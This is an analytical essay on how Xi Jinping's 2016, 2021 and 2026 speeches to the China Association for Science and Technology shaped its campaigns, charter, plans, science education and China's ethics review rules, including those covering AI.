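Xi asked the most of CAST in his 2016 speech, when he asked it to become more open, act as a hub and a platform, "lengthen its arms" to reach the grassroots, and organise a campaign urging scientists to compete in innovation (创新争先行动). In 2021 he asked it to promote the "scientist spirit", the official term for patriotic and selfless research, and to build openness, trust and cooperation with scientists abroad. In 2026, according to the text in the *Hubei Daily*, he asked only that CAST keep exploring and innovating as it carried out the four services.

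None of these tasks is about AI, but CAST can easily fit AI into them. A robot exhibition counts as public science education, and advice on regulating algorithms counts as help with official decisions. Because these duties are so broad, it is hard to tell which of CAST's activities result from a speech. Useful clues are whether the relevant document cites the speech, whether the work began before the speech, and whether another body ordered it.

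### The campaign Xi ordered by name

The 2016 campaign passes these checks better than anything else CAST has done. The day after Xi spoke, Liu Yunshan, then a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, told the delegates to organise it, in *科技工作者要争做创新发展的时代先锋* (2016). The delegates publicly appealed to scientists to take part. On 2 June Li Yuanchao, then China's vice-president, called the campaign an "explicit requirement" of Xi's in his speech closing the congress, *为建设世界科技强国创新争先建功立业* (2016). A year later CAST and three government departments gave out the first national awards under the campaign's name (全国创新争先奖).

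The order came first, then a citation of it, then a new programme. However, Li Yuanchao also mentioned that Premier Li Keqiang had written a special instruction about the campaign. Chinese leaders usually write such instructions on proposals that officials have sent them, so the idea may well have come from CAST itself, in which case Xi's speech gave it the highest possible endorsement.

The campaign continued after 2016 with updated wording. According to CAST's summary for its branches, delegates at the 2021 congress issued a new appeal called "self-reliance and strength, compete in innovation" (自立自强 创新争先), in which CAST put Xi's newer slogan in front of the old one.

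Xi's other request in 2016, for a more open CAST that reached further down, supported a reorganisation that was already under way. Liu told the delegates to follow a reform plan for CAST that the Party leadership had already approved. Li traced the reform to a 2015 central document on all the mass organisations, and said the reform had to stop CAST from behaving like a government office and losing touch with its members. He also explained the slogans. A "hub", for example, was to connect scientists with one another and link companies, universities and research institutes.

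### What reached the branches

After a congress, CAST's local associations and societies hold meetings to study what the leaders said. In 2021 CAST gave them a summary that goes through Xi's speech point by point. It leaves out all three mentions of AI, his warning that technology could become a source of risk, and his request for better rules on ethics review.

| CAST-related text, 2021 | Mentions of AI | What it says on ethics |
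|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech in full | 3 | Improve ethics review rules; academicians should observe research ethics |
| CAST's summary of the speech | 0 | Academicians should observe research ethics |
| CAST's amended charter | 0 | Strengthen ethics in science and technology |
| CAST's summary of its 2021–2025 plan | 0 | Nothing |

Although the full 2021 speech was public, the summary written for study meetings is a fair guide to what CAST wanted its branches to remember, which was self-reliance, core technologies and less paperwork for researchers. Things had changed a little by 2026. The official news summary of the 2026 speech, which the *Hubei Daily* printed beside the full text, kept the point about ethics and safety, but its sentence on ethical standards shortened "AI, the life sciences and other key fields" to "key fields".

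Delegates also chose what to take from the speeches. *Chongqing Daily* (重庆日报, 2021) interviewed the city's delegation as it left the hall. Chen Juan, who helped run a laboratory for infectious diseases at Chongqing Medical University, said that China was well behind the United States, Japan and Europe in developing drugs. She called new drugs a "chokepoint" problem and wanted more basic research to solve it. Chen applied a general phrase to her own field, which is probably how most scientists use these speeches. Using them this way spreads the leadership's vocabulary quickly, but it doesn't direct scientists to do work they were not already inclined to do.

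### The charter and the five-year plans

CAST's charter, as delegates amended it on 30 May 2021, has a sentence about openness, trust and cooperation with the international scientific community that matches Xi's speech of two days earlier almost word for word. Shared drafting could explain the match, as it could for the charter's phrase about the mission of self-reliance, but a clue suggests the sentence was copied late.

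According to CAST's summary, dated the same day, the amendments added two older formulas to the charter's statement of purpose: that innovation is at the core of China's modernisation, and that self-reliance is the "strategic support" of national development. Both come from the Party's October 2020 meeting, but neither is in the charter as published. The summary may have been based on an earlier draft, with the drafters then replacing the 2020 wording with what Xi had just said, or it may be careless. If the first explanation is right, the speech changed the charter within two days, though only its phrasing.

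The amendments also gave CAST a duty to strengthen ethics in science and technology. The duty appears in a charter article on research integrity and good academic conduct, which calls on scientists to regulate themselves, whereas Xi had asked in 2021 for laws, review rules and a regulatory framework. A learned society can write a code of conduct and expel members who break it, but it has no power to stop a company from releasing a product.

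The same congress adopted a plan for 2021–2025 with seven areas of work and 34 measures. The areas were political guidance, links between science and the economy, academic exchange, public science education, policy advice, foreign contacts and reform of CAST itself. Apart from foreign contacts, these are roughly the four services, with political work added at the start and reform at the end. CAST's summary of the plan contains no numerical targets. By 2025 CAST was to achieve "notable" results in building its system of services.

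More plans followed from that one. CAST's *中国科协组织建设“十四五”规划*, on building up its own organisation, tells associations and societies at every level to use it as their guide. It opens by listing the documents it is based on: the national five-year plan, the national science plan to 2035, CAST's charter, CAST's own five-year plan and two other CAST documents. Xi's 2021 speech is not on the list. The main trace of his speeches is the phrase "building a world scientific power", his headline goal in 2016, which appears in the title of one of the CAST documents.

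According to Gao Yali's report, the delegates to the July 2026 congress said in their resolution on CAST's plan for 2026–2030 that the plan set out "key indicators and measures" and followed the Party's recent congress and plenary sessions and the national five-year plan. They did not name Xi's speech of two days earlier as a basis for the plan, and Gao's account of the congress's resolutions does not mention AI or ethics. CAST must have written most of the plan before Xi spoke.

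According to Xinhua's *Senior CPC official calls on sci-tech workers to serve country through innovation* (2026), Cai Qi told science associations to strengthen ideological guidance, align their work with national priorities and extend their services to "emerging sectors". The report does not name these sectors, but they probably include AI companies, many of whose engineers work outside the universities and state institutes where CAST is strongest.

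### Public science education and robots

CAST reaches the general public mostly through science education, where it followed orders from other bodies. The State Council's *Outline of the Nationwide Scientific Literacy Action Plan* (2021) sets the priorities up to 2035 for five groups: young people, rural residents, industrial workers, the elderly and officials. The State Council completed it on 3 June 2021, six days after Xi's speech, so work on the plan must have begun before he spoke.

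The State Council's outline sets numerical targets for scientific literacy, which CAST's own plan does not. More than 15% of citizens were to be scientifically literate by 2025 and 25% by 2035, according to *普及科学,为创新培植肥沃土壤*, an article that quotes Ren Fujun, the head of a CAST research institute. Ren traces the Party's interest in the subject to a scientific society founded in 1940 at its wartime base in Yan'an. CAST cited the outline and its own education plan as the basis for its plan for science education standards, which covers areas from exhibition equipment to evaluation.

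In 2025 CAST led China's first national science popularisation month, which expanded the older Popularisation Day. The legislature had required the month in its December 2024 revision of the law on science popularisation. State companies, universities and science associations in industrial parks held nearly 3,000 events for it, *Science and Technology Daily* reported in January 2026.

The newspaper's review of the year includes some uses of AI, but does not credit CAST with them. One company put AI holograms and digital characters into restaurants and collected data on how children interacted with them to improve its products. The newspaper presents this as a good example of a business opening its technology to the public, but it is also market research on children, which raises the question of consent. A centre in Shenzhen comes closer to what Xi wanted on ethics by explaining the ethical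 problems of brain–computer interfaces to the public and gathering cases through public hearings.

CAST's best-known event connected with AI, the World Robot Conference, is older than all three speeches, which date from 2016 onwards. CAST, the industry ministry and the city government hosted the first one in Beijing in November 2015, and Xi sent it a letter of congratulation. The speeches can't have prompted the conference, although they have no doubt made it easier to justify.

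### From a sentence on ethics review to binding rules

Xi's 2021 request for better ethics review may have prompted two policy documents. In March 2022 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on strengthening the ethical governance of science and technology (关于加强科技伦理治理的意见). In September 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies, including CAST, issued trial measures on ethics review (科技伦理审查办法（试行）), which took effect that December.

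Work on ethics review had begun well before the speech, however. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, which caused an outcry in China and abroad. In July 2019 a Party reform commission chaired by Xi approved a plan for a national science and technology ethics committee. When Xi raised ethics review with the CAST delegates two years later, he was describing a policy he had already begun. The stated reasons for the 2022 opinions are the growing number of ethical problems and the gaps in existing rules. The 2023 measures cite those opinions and the law on scientific and technological progress as their basis.

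The opinions gave learned societies the supporting role of involving their members in ethics governance and encouraging self-regulation, which is close to what CAST's charter already said. The institutions doing the research had to review it. Under the measures, a university, institute or company working in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution.

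For research on data and algorithms, the committee checks whether the project complies with the rules on data security and personal information, and whether the design of the system is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Some projects must then go to a second panel of experts. The measures list seven types of research that need this, and three of them concern AI:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
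- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

A chatbot with a mass audience could plausibly fall under the second heading, which reflects the Party's concern with controlling public opinion. Nothing on the list depends on a model's general capability or on whether people could still correct it if it went wrong. A company developing a very powerful model for internal use might not trigger a second review.

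CAST was one of ten bodies that issued the measures. This is firm evidence that it took part in making rules that cover AI, but much weaker evidence that it led the work, because the science ministry was listed first and government departments and local authorities do the supervising. In Shanghai, for example, the city's science commission (上海市科委) reported the creation of the first municipal ethics committee and its working rules.

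Rules written specifically for AI also came from elsewhere. In September 2021, four months after Xi's May speech, a national expert committee on AI governance published ethical norms for everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The science ministry's notice, *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), lists six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. The basic requirements include protecting privacy and keeping AI controllable and trustworthy. The committee said it was carrying out the 2017 national AI development plan and adding detail to the 2019 principles on AI governance. Because both documents predate the speech, the norms probably did not result from it, despite the timing.

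### Clear orders and vague ones

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang offers a way to understand this pattern. In *How China Escaped the Poverty Trap* (2016) and later work, Ang argues that Chinese leaders vary how clear their instructions are, often on purpose. Some directives clearly permit or forbid something. Others are vague, and local officials take them as an invitation to experiment within limits. If an experiment works, the leadership can later endorse it in clearer terms.

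Xi's order to run the 2016 campaign was clear, and CAST carried it out in a form that outsiders can recognise. The four services, by contrast, are a very vague directive. On Ang's account that is not necessarily a failing, since it leaves CAST free to try things that Xi would not have thought of. Vague words can also lead to precise action when an agency has real powers. Four days after the 2016 speech, which did not mention auditors, the National Audit Office cited the conference in instructing its auditors to distinguish honest mistakes in research spending from deliberate violations.

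Ang's theory fits CAST less well in one respect. Ang mostly studied local governments trying to make their economies grow, which could measure success by investment and tax revenue, and whose officials had strong reasons to care about both. CAST has no comparable measure. In 2021 it reported that it had fully accomplished the main tasks of the previous five years, and in its summary it supported this mostly by listing things it had set up, such as a platform linking researchers with businesses and a network of think tanks. The summary has no information on how many companies used the platform or whether any official took the think tanks' advice. In 2026 the delegates called the next such report "comprehensive and objective".

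CAST's duties are so broad that, with nobody outside checking the results, almost anything it does can count as carrying out the general secretary's instructions. CAST will almost certainly meet the indicators in the 2026–2030 plan if they count events and platforms. They could set a stricter standard if they measure effects, such as what people know about AI or how many projects an ethics committee sends back.
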